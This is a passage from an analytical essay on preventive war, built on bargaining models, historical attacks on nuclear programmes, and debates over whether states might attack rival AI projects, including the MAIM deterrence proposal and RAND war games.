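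Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream, δ the discount factor, and *M* what a side could secure by fighting. Bargaining fails if

δ*M*<sub>rising</sub>(next period) − *M*<sub>rising</sub>(now) > *B* − [*M*<sub>rising</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>declining</sub>(now)]

The left side measures how much power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, or what remains after each party has received as much as it could get from war. In the example, the surplus is 10 − (2 + 6) = 2. The fast shift gives 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, more than the surplus, and the slow one gives only 0.07.

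This condition covers every peaceful deal the rising side would have reason to keep, whoever makes the offers. If the declining side made the offers after the fast shift, it could keep a stream worth 5 instead of 3, and peace would be worth up to 5.5, which is still not enough. For drops between about 4 and 24 points, though, the result depends on who makes the offers, because bargaining power, as Powell puts it, gives a state a cushion against decline.

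Very rapid technological progress could be dangerous even if weapons became no more destructive, because it could shift power faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the past century ran ten times faster, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. At that speed, the first Soviet test would have come five months after the first American one, rather than four years after. Speeding up the slow shift in the worked example tenfold produces the fast one.

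Growth can make the problem worse. Suppose the prize's yield doubles to 2 per period from the next period on. War now is then worth 12.3 to the declining side, and the best offer under the slow shift is worth 12.16, so it attacks even when the shift is slow. This is because the rising side can hand over only today's yield today, and that is now a smaller part of what is at stake. But these figures are based on the assumption that leaders value twice the wealth twice as much. If 30% of a much richer world would satisfy them, growth would ease the conflict, as Rendall and colleagues suggest it might.

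### The cost of the war

Powell also works out a case in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, whoever wins, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining side attacks if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). The drop has to exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize, and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. No drop is large enough if war destroys half the prize or more.

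A war between two countries with secure nuclear forces would probably destroy far more than half of what either wanted. On this reasoning, a preventive attack makes sense against a rival that has no working weapon yet or whose weapons the attacker believes it can destroy. For a government that thinks this way, the deadline for attacking is the day its rival's first weapon is ready.

The rising side can sometimes remove the reason to attack it by limiting its own strength. Fearon sees an example in older European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Iran did something similar in 2015, when it agreed to send most of its enriched uranium abroad and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 while Iran was still keeping to the nuclear limits, so the stronger side's promises can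 be unreliable too.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon found that war of this kind requires a jump in power. If the weaker side can make small enough concessions, fighting is never better for it than making the next one. Powell adds that the jump may have to be large to cause war if fighting would bring heavy losses. A first nuclear weapon is about as close to such a jump as anything in international politics, although a growing stock of enriched uranium makes the change somewhat more gradual.

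### Suspicion of a hidden programme

The declining side may not know exactly what is coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm rather than from economic growth, and a government may be able to hide such a decision. If rivals could see every decision to arm, the threat of preventive war would deter arming and there would be peace. When they can't, a government may try to finish a weapon before anyone notices. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

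In the worked example, the declining side might attack on little evidence. Suppose it suspects that its rival has a secret programme that will cut the declining side's chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.4 in the next period. If it puts the probability of this above about 15%, even the best peaceful offer is too small, so it could attack while believing that the programme probably doesn't exist.

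Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. The threat of an effective attack deters states from starting weapons programmes, so the suspicions that remain are mostly false. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programmes. Their model includes a delay between investing in a weapon and gaining power from it, which gives the other side time to attack. This delay is the model's key innovation, according to a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that disputes some of their points about Iraq.

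*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) studies new military technologies more generally. If one side already has the technology, war is more likely when the other side getting it would cause a large, likely and lasting shift in power. If neither has it, war is more likely when one side has a better chance than the other of getting it. A technology that both sides would get at the same time is less likely to lead to war in this way, however destructive it is.

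In a later model by Bas and Coe, one state monitors another's nuclear programme imperfectly and attacks only once a bomb seems imminent. The programme advances at random times, and the watching state discovers its progress at random times. The results include surprise nuclear tests, crises over suspected progress, and possibly wars fought by mistake.

A state can be surprised by a rival's weapons programme, or attack a suspected one on doubtful evidence. In July 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that officials had linked to the nerve agent VX, on evidence that many experts later doubted. Chemical and biological programmes are easier to hide than nuclear ones, which makes both surprises and mistakes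 more likely.

### Allison's 16 cases

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, popularised the term "Thucydides' Trap". His book *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century, 12 of which ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France with a reunified Germany.

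Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan object to how Allison chose and classified the cases. The list is not a random sample, and historians are more likely to remember a rivalry that ended in a great war. If they overlooked another 16 rivalries that ended peacefully, the true proportion leading to war would be 37.5% rather than 75%. Several cases are also debatable. Allison treats Japan in 1941 as the rising power and the United States as the ruling one, but Japan's economy was far smaller, and Japan attacked partly because an American oil embargo meant it would soon be weaker. This fits the commitment problem quite well, except that the state Allison calls rising was the one that expected to decline. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley similarly argue that the most dangerous states are rising powers whose growth has begun to stall.

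The list therefore can't show how likely war between the United States and China is. It is an even weaker guide to the likelihood of nuclear use, because only the last two peaceful cases involved any nuclear-armed state.

Fearon makes a modest claim for preventive motives. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but also cites Jack Levy's argument that such motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. In July 1914, for example, German leaders feared Russian growth but seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so misjudgement also played a part.

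### American restraint towards the Soviet Union

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had a large lead for several years afterwards. Its leaders expected to lose this advantage to a hostile rival, which is close to the textbook condition for preventive war. Such a war would almost certainly have been nuclear.

Some American officials wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech calling for starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the White House disowned it. A few days later, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week. In 1954 a military study group suggested to President Eisenhower that the United States might deliberately bring on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs.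 He turned the idea down, and a national security paper that December formally rejected preventive war.

In a 1953 letter that Powell cites, Eisenhower told his secretary of state that permanent readiness might cost so much that it drove the country to war or dictatorship. If so, he wrote, Americans might have to ask whether they had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment. He apparently believed that deterrence would work but worried about the expense. Powell treats this expense as a separate cause of war, one that can operate without any shift in power. If a war would destroy 10% of both sides' resources and deterring each other uses up 12% of them every year, at least one side does better by fighting. The United States proved able to bear the expense, and its military spending fell from about 14% of national output in 1953 to about 5% in the late 1970s.

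The United States held back in the first few years partly because it was militarily weak. It had only about ten atomic bombs in 1946. The Harmon report, a 1949 military review, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

The early 1950s are better evidence of restraint, because by 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many. Moral objections clearly mattered. NSC 68, a major policy review from 1950, called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans as well as unlikely to succeed. But Soviet forces could still have devastated Europe, and nobody knew how to occupy or govern a defeated Soviet Union. It's hard to tell how long the moral objections would have lasted if the United States had been certain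 it could win easily.

### China's first bomb

Between 1961 and 1964, American officials considered sabotage, air strikes and an invasion by forces from Taiwan to stop China from getting the bomb. A 1963 memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff also listed the use of a tactical nuclear weapon as an option. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

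A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much and that a strike would only delay China's nuclear program. President Johnson's advisers decided in September against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Less than eight years after the test, President Nixon visited Beijing. The power shift Kennedy had feared turned out to be far less dangerous than he expected, so attacking in 1963 would probably have meant going to war because of a mistaken forecast.

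The Soviet Union debated attacking China in 1969, after the two countries fought on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Arkady Shevchenko, another Soviet diplomat, who later defected, wrote that the defence minister had favoured a massive nuclear attack. The threat may have been partly a bluff to make China negotiate, and border talks began in October. By then China had some nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying them all.

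### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other country before, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. A model built only on relative strength leaves out these factors. The United States did not consider bombing British or French reactors, for example, although both countries were about to become much more powerful. Most of the actual attacks took place in wars already under way, including the Allied raids on heavy-water production in Norway and the strikes during the Iran-Iraq War.

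The main peacetime exception was Israel's raid in June 1981, when eight aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor with conventional bombs. Iraq did not retaliate, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argues that the raid turned a slow and uncertain nuclear effort into a determined, secret one. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended that programme in 1991. Nobody can know whether the raid helped, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

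The case that an early attack succeeded is stronger for Syria. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in the eastern desert that North Korea had helped to build. President Bush had declined to bomb it, partly because American intelligence had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate. Islamic State later captured the area around the site.

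The largest case is the attack on Iran in June 2025. Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders on 13 June. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Before the attack, international inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel therefore acted on Iran's capability and on suspicion, much as Debs and Monteiro would expect of a strong state facing ambiguous evidence. Iran was also unusually weak, because Israel had damaged its air defences and its ally Hezbollah the year before. Since Iran was likely to recover, Israel had a reason to attack soon.

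After the attack, inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, and a ceasefire began in April. Bombing a programme usually delays it, and the attacker may face the same choice again within months, whereas in the bargaining model a war settles the dispute for good.

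### What the record shows about weapons of mass destruction

No known preventive attack has used nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered preventive nuclear attacks but decided against them. When nuclear-armed states attacked weapons programmes, they used conventional weapons against countries that had no nuclear weapons.

This pattern fits the claim that preventive war is attractive only when the attacker expects to lose little. It also suggests that better conventional weapons make a preventive attack more tempting but remove much of the military reason to use nuclear weapons in it.

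There are too few cases to prove much more, and luck may again be part of the explanation. Perhaps three came close enough to an early attack to count: the United States with the Soviet Union, the United States with China, and the Soviet Union with China. All three also unfolded over years, which gave leaders time to argue, consult rivals and find that they could accept the result.

### How a conventional preventive war could end in their use

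The country under attack may already have weapons that the attacker doesn't know about or can't destroy. If a preventive war aims to remove the regime, the regime loses most of its reasons for not using them. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had authority to use them if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack. The American-led coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so nobody learned what Saddam Hussein would have done if his government had been about to fall.

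The attacker might also turn to nuclear weapons if conventional ones failed. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that some American defence officials doubted whether conventional bombs could destroy Fordow, and thought that destroying it might take a tactical nuclear weapon. President Trump was reportedly not considering one. But a government that had gone to war to stop a rival from building a nuclear bomb, and then found the main plant intact under a mountain, would face a harder decision about using nuclear weapons than it did before the war. Deeper tunnels make a plant more likely to survive, and digging them is a cheap response to better conventional bombs.

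Retaliation could have the same effect. Israeli and American defences stopped most of the missiles Iran fired at Israel in June 2025, but the others killed about 30 people. If the interceptors had run out or the missiles had carried nerve agents, many more people could have died, and Israel might have considered using nuclear weapons, which it has never officially confirmed having.

A nuclear-armed ally of the country under attack could also join in. This was one reason for Kennedy to approach Khrushchev before acting against China, which still had a defence treaty with the Soviet Union. Iran had no ally willing to fight for it in 2025. A preventive attack on a country with such an ally could begin with conventional bombs on a laboratory and become a confrontation between nuclear powers.

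The slowest effect of early attacks is on what other governments decide to do about their own weapons programmes. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but held back, largely because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. North Korea now has perhaps 50 nuclear weapons, and nobody has attacked it. A government that compares its fate with those of Iraq and Iran may conclude that a half-finished programme is the most dangerous kind to have, and that it should either give up early or finish in secret as fast as it can. If several governments choose to finish, their rivals will have more suspected programmes to investigate and less time to find out which are real.

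## Attacks meant to stop a rival's advanced AI

A government that expected a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI might attack the rival's AI project, much as Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The targets would be data centres, power plants and computer networks, so the attack would not have to involve weapons of mass destruction. But the countries furthest ahead in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and a war that began this way could become nuclear.

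Anyone who expects a country to attack a rival's AI project must believe that the first country to build advanced AI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage, that other countries would foresee this, that an attack could stop the project or delay it long enough to matter, and that some government would risk nuclear war to try.

A government would have to expect AI to give its rival an enormous advantage before it had reason to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish such a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. Only a strategic monopoly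 would put a nuclear-armed rival's survival in doubt, and it is still unclear whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who considers it unlikely. But they point out that fear could be enough, since a government that wrongly expects to end up at a rival's mercy has the same reason to attack as one that is right.

### When an attack would tempt a leader

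Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, built a framework for judging the danger in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the question as political rather than technical, asking what leaders would do if AI kept advancing rapidly towards AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025).

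| Variable | Attack is more tempting if | Attack is less tempting if |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | It will be large, fast and lasting | AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces |
| How well an attack would work | The project depends on a few vulnerable sites | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and duplicated |
| What an attack would cost | The attacker expects to avoid a general war | The victim is likely to retaliate heavily |
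| Whether conflict looks inevitable | The rival seems bound to attack or make extreme demands later | The rival seems willing to leave others alone |

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country to develop it. If AI spreads slowly, a country that falls behind can expect to catch up. A slow shift in power also eases the commitment problem, because it leaves time for a deal.

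Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is plausible because several conditions would have to hold at once. Even a leader who is certain that AGI will transform the world might not attack, either because too many data centres would survive or because the victim might respond with nuclear weapons.

### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

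Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

Their four variables suggest why. A country that is behind has to act on a forecast about a technology nobody has yet built. Its leaders may doubt that AGI is possible or that the rival is close, and they can still hope to catch up or steal the technology. A country that already has AGI knows what it can do and roughly what a rival would need to build it. If AGI has also improved that country's missile defences or hacking, an attack may seem more effective and less risky.

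Israel's attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran fit this pattern, since Israel is widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East. But none of those countries had nuclear weapons, and the United States let its own nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union, which was much stronger than any of them.

A government with AGI might also see no need to attack a rival that was years behind, and unless AGI let it prevent nuclear retaliation, war would be as dangerous for it as before. The finding also only compares two probabilities, and one could be four times the other while both were low (1% and 0.25%, for example).

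Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, worry more about an attack by the country that is behind. They argue that an American superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would permanently undermine China's security, so an American race to build it could provoke China to attack. They consider whether the United States might avoid this by misleading China about its progress, or because China thinks its own chance of winning is too good to risk a war. If they are right, a close race may be less likely to provoke an attack than one in which China is clearly losing.

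### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such attacks could help keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A country that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it might use the AI to dominate them, or it might lose control of the AI, which could then threaten everyone. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that foresees this has little reason to start it.

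They illustrate the possible responses with a ladder:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages, hacking their devices, spying on their facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, secretly degrading training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupting data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
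| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training a large AI system is unpredictable even without interference, so its developers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

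The system depends on AI projects being easier to attack than to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government could not easily escape the threat by building its data centres underground. They might take three to five times as long to build as ordinary data centres, and total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

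They therefore think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, and that governments need only recognise it, not spend a long time negotiating a treaty. But they think keeping it stable will take effort. They want governments to explain in advance how they would respond, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They also suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. They intend the standoff to last only until countries can verify what others are building.

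MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear-armed government retaliates after an unmistakable attack on its own country. Under MAIM, the government would have to attack first, against a country that might also have nuclear weapons, because of what that country's researchers might soon achieve. This is closer to the threat of preventive war in Debs and Monteiro's model, which keeps the peace when rivals can see who is arming but leads to mistaken attacks when they can't.

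### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Three RAND researchers examined the proposal soon after it appeared (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025), and one of them later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit all of the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

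If that is right, a government that relied on force would have to choose between an attack too small to work and one that would probably destroy its own country as well. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that sabotage doesn't have to be complete. A disarming nuclear strike can fail disastrously if a few missiles survive, but a few surviving data centres matter less. If a project needed all of a country's chips for four months and lost nine-tenths of them, the same work would take more than three years. But better algorithms could shorten that delay, and the victim could use the time to damage the attacker's AI projects.

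Iran did not go to war over the Stuxnet cyberattack, which suggests that covert sabotage need not lead to escalation. But Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and had far more of them a few years later, so sabotage may only delay a rival's program.

Covert sabotage also has a weakness as a deterrent. If developers think a failed training run was bad luck, they will try again. Sabotage can deter them only if they know, or at least suspect, that a rival did it and will do it again. But a more obvious attack is more likely to provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by making each side's willingness to sabotage common knowledge, but developers still can't tell from a general warning which failures were attacks.

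Deterrence also requires a recognisable red line. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, but they have no comparable measure of how close an AI project is to superintelligence. A government might choose to act when AI begins to speed up AI research, but Rendall and colleagues say this may have already started, given how much AI engineers now rely on coding agents. A later threshold would make an attack easier to justify but might leave too little time to carry it out.

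Other critics also focus on deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published a reply titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite them when arguing that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless.

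Detecting an AI project may be easier than knowing when to attack it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, expects China to follow American AI development closely and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent this (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*). But it also says that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies could therefore report accurately what an American company was doing without convincing their government that it was dangerous.

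Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree about whether governments should protect their data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening them and building in redundancy, because a country is less likely to attack when it expects to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable, because otherwise nothing would stop a country from racing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win or restrict the race. The resilience it proposes includes ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

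Dispersing a powerful model may make it easier to steal. Katzke and Futerman point out that protecting it from theft may require extreme centralisation, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Theft might remove part of the reason to attack, though, since a country that can copy its rival's best model has less to fear from coming second.

Governments have already attacked data centres for other reasons. In March 2026 Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. A peacetime missile attack by a nuclear-armed country on a data centre in Virginia would be far more dangerous, because American officials might not know until the missiles landed whether they carried nuclear warheads or whether the data centre was the only target.

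### Exercises and war games

RAND has run exercises to see how people might react to news that a rival was close to AGI. In *Two Moonshots*, participants discussed a crisis with a simulated national security adviser and recommended what the American president should do. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for help.

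*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. Participants who believed the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

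These results fit Burdette and Demelash's framework, but they are weak evidence about war. RAND did not randomly assign beliefs to the participants, so people who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour aggressive policies. Everyone played an American official, and their choices had no real consequences. "More aggressive" can also mean helping American companies move faster rather than bombing Chinese ones. A better test would give similar groups different briefings about how long an AI lead would last and then compare their choices.

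Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries losing the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. This seems to contradict Burdette and Demelash's finding that an attack to prevent a monopoly is the less likely kind. But the game is about a race to superintelligence, so players may start out believing that the technology is possible and decisive. Real leaders would have to reach that conclusion themselves before risking a nuclear war.

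RAND has also built a mathematical model of the race, in which countries weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. This trade-off is an assumption of the model, so the results aren't evidence of whether real governments weigh benefits and risks this way.

### What leaders seem to believe

Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race for advanced AI. They note that President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that his administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

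Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would launch a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Even so, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They add that a race could make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

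Leaders might also doubt that the advantage would be so large. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy victories, because armies adapt quickly to what their enemies do. Leaders who agree would have less reason to attack early.

Patell and Guest say that a rival of the United States might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The rival is in danger only if all three are true, so moderate doubts about each can add up to strong doubt about the danger.

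Suppose that a leader considers domination by a rival as bad as nuclear war. An attack on the rival's AI project has a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war. If it doesn't, it halves the chance *p* that the rival will dominate the leader's country. Waiting therefore has a chance *p* of disaster, while attacking has a chance of

0.2 + 0.8 × *p*/2 = 0.2 + 0.4*p*

Attacking is the safer choice only if *p* is above one third.

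| Advantage is possible | Rival will get it | Rival will use it this way | Chance of domination | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | Wait |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% | Attack |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 26% | Wait |

The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the danger can grow as a leader becomes more confident. They also support Patell and Guest's view that the United States could make an attack less likely without winning its rivals' complete trust. In the last row, the leader is just as worried about the technology as in the row above, but less worried about how the rival will use it.

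### The risk of convincing leaders

Warning leaders about the power of advanced AI may therefore make a preventive attack more likely. Clark thinks most people would say policymakers should know what is coming, but he doesn't consider this a complete answer. Rendall and colleagues argue that officials who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to take seriously the danger of losing control of AI.

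Keeping leaders uninformed is a poor long-term solution, because they will probably find out anyway if AI does become that powerful. They might then change their minds suddenly, during a crisis, with little time to consult experts or talk to the other side. Early warnings would at least let them debate the evidence and consider other responses, as American officials did for several years before China's first nuclear test.

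The effect of warnings about advanced AI also depends on which claims leaders hear. An attack is most tempting to leaders who believe, among other things, that the first country to get AGI will stay ahead. A leader could expect AI to be very powerful but doubt that any country would keep its lead for long, or that bombing data centres would help. In RAND's exercise, participants who worried about AI's danger to everyone tended to favour an agreement with China, so some warnings may even make conflict less likely.

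Warnings can also be exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story that China is racing for lasting dominance through superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which would benefit from lighter regulation. If the story is wrong, repeating it could make China more likely to join the race.

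Another danger is that only one government comes to see an AI project as a weapon. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, even though DeepMind belongs to a private company. If Chinese leaders came to see an American project as a weapon while American leaders still saw it as a commercial product, the American leaders might not realize that they needed to reassure China.

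## Hidden capabilities and misjudged strength

Two governments that disagree about who would win a war may find no settlement that both accept. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 1, and war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each. If each thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, each values war at 0.6 and refuses any smaller share. Their demands add up to 1.2, which is more than the prize is worth.

At least one of them must be wrong, since the true chances add up to 1. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, no deal satisfies both when

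*p* + *r* − 1 > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The left side is their combined overconfidence, and the right side is the total cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2. If each had put its chance of winning at 0.58, the left side would be 0.16, and both would have preferred an even split to war.

The more destructive a war would be, the larger the misjudgment needed to cause it. If the damage to each side would exceed half the value of the prize, even two governments that were both certain of winning could reach a deal. A nuclear war would usually do far more damage than that. Misjudged strength is therefore most dangerous when a leader also expects to escape most of the damage, or when the war starts with conventional weapons and the losing side has nuclear ones.

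### Why governments don't just compare notes

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Fearon thinks this doesn't explain why they go on disagreeing, since rational governments should realise that they can't both be right, and they could tell each other what they know. He argues that each has a reason to mislead the other. A weak state that seems strong gets a better deal, so its rival has good reason to distrust what it says.

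Suppose B doesn't know whether A has a secret weapon. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if it has the weapon and 0.4 if it doesn't. War still leaves each side 0.1 worse off, so A will accept a share of 0.6 if it has the weapon and 0.3 if it doesn't. B can ensure peace by offering 0.6, but this is twice what A would accept without the weapon. If B offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when A has no weapon, but when A has one, A fights, and the war is worth only 0.2 to B. The low offer is better for B on average if B thinks the chance that A has the weapon is below 60%.

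| A's chance of winning with the weapon | Without it | Cost of war to each side | B makes the low offer if it puts the chance of a weapon below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.1 | 33% |
| 70% | 40% | 0.2 | 43% |

A more powerful secret weapon makes B readier to gamble, because a certain peace becomes more expensive.

A could claim to have the weapon, but it would claim this even if it didn't. It could prove the claim with a demonstration, but B might then learn how to counter the weapon. If a demonstration cut A's chance of winning to 0.45, B would concede no more than 0.55, which is less than the 0.6 A expects from fighting with the weapon still secret. So A keeps quiet, B makes the low offer, and they fight a war that B would have conceded more to avoid.

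### How fast technical change could widen the disagreement

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that faster technological change will probably increase the amount and value of private information. One reason is that armies learn the most about new weapons by fighting with them. If weapons change every few years while major wars are decades apart, governments will have to guess at the capabilities of more of each other's forces.

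Software is also hard to count. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but two data centres that look the same from orbit may run very different AI systems. Some advantages, such as a way to exploit a flaw in an enemy's command network, disappear once the enemy knows about them.

However, if both governments are very unsure who would win but give each side a 50% chance, they can make the same deals as before. The danger comes when they disagree about the odds, because each side knows different things or interprets the uncertainty in its own favor. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite earlier models in which a wider range of possible strengths makes conflict more likely.

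AI might also help governments spy on each other, which would reduce private information. But it might help them keep secrets too, and it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

### When to show a secret weapon

Some military advantages depend almost entirely on secrecy, unlike a tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine when governments disclose such "clandestine capabilities". A secret weapon can't deter anyone, but revealing it may let the enemy develop a defence. Green and Long argue that disclosure can be worthwhile in a long peacetime rivalry, especially if the advantage isn't unique and the enemy would struggle to respond. Most earlier scholars expected governments to keep these weapons secret.

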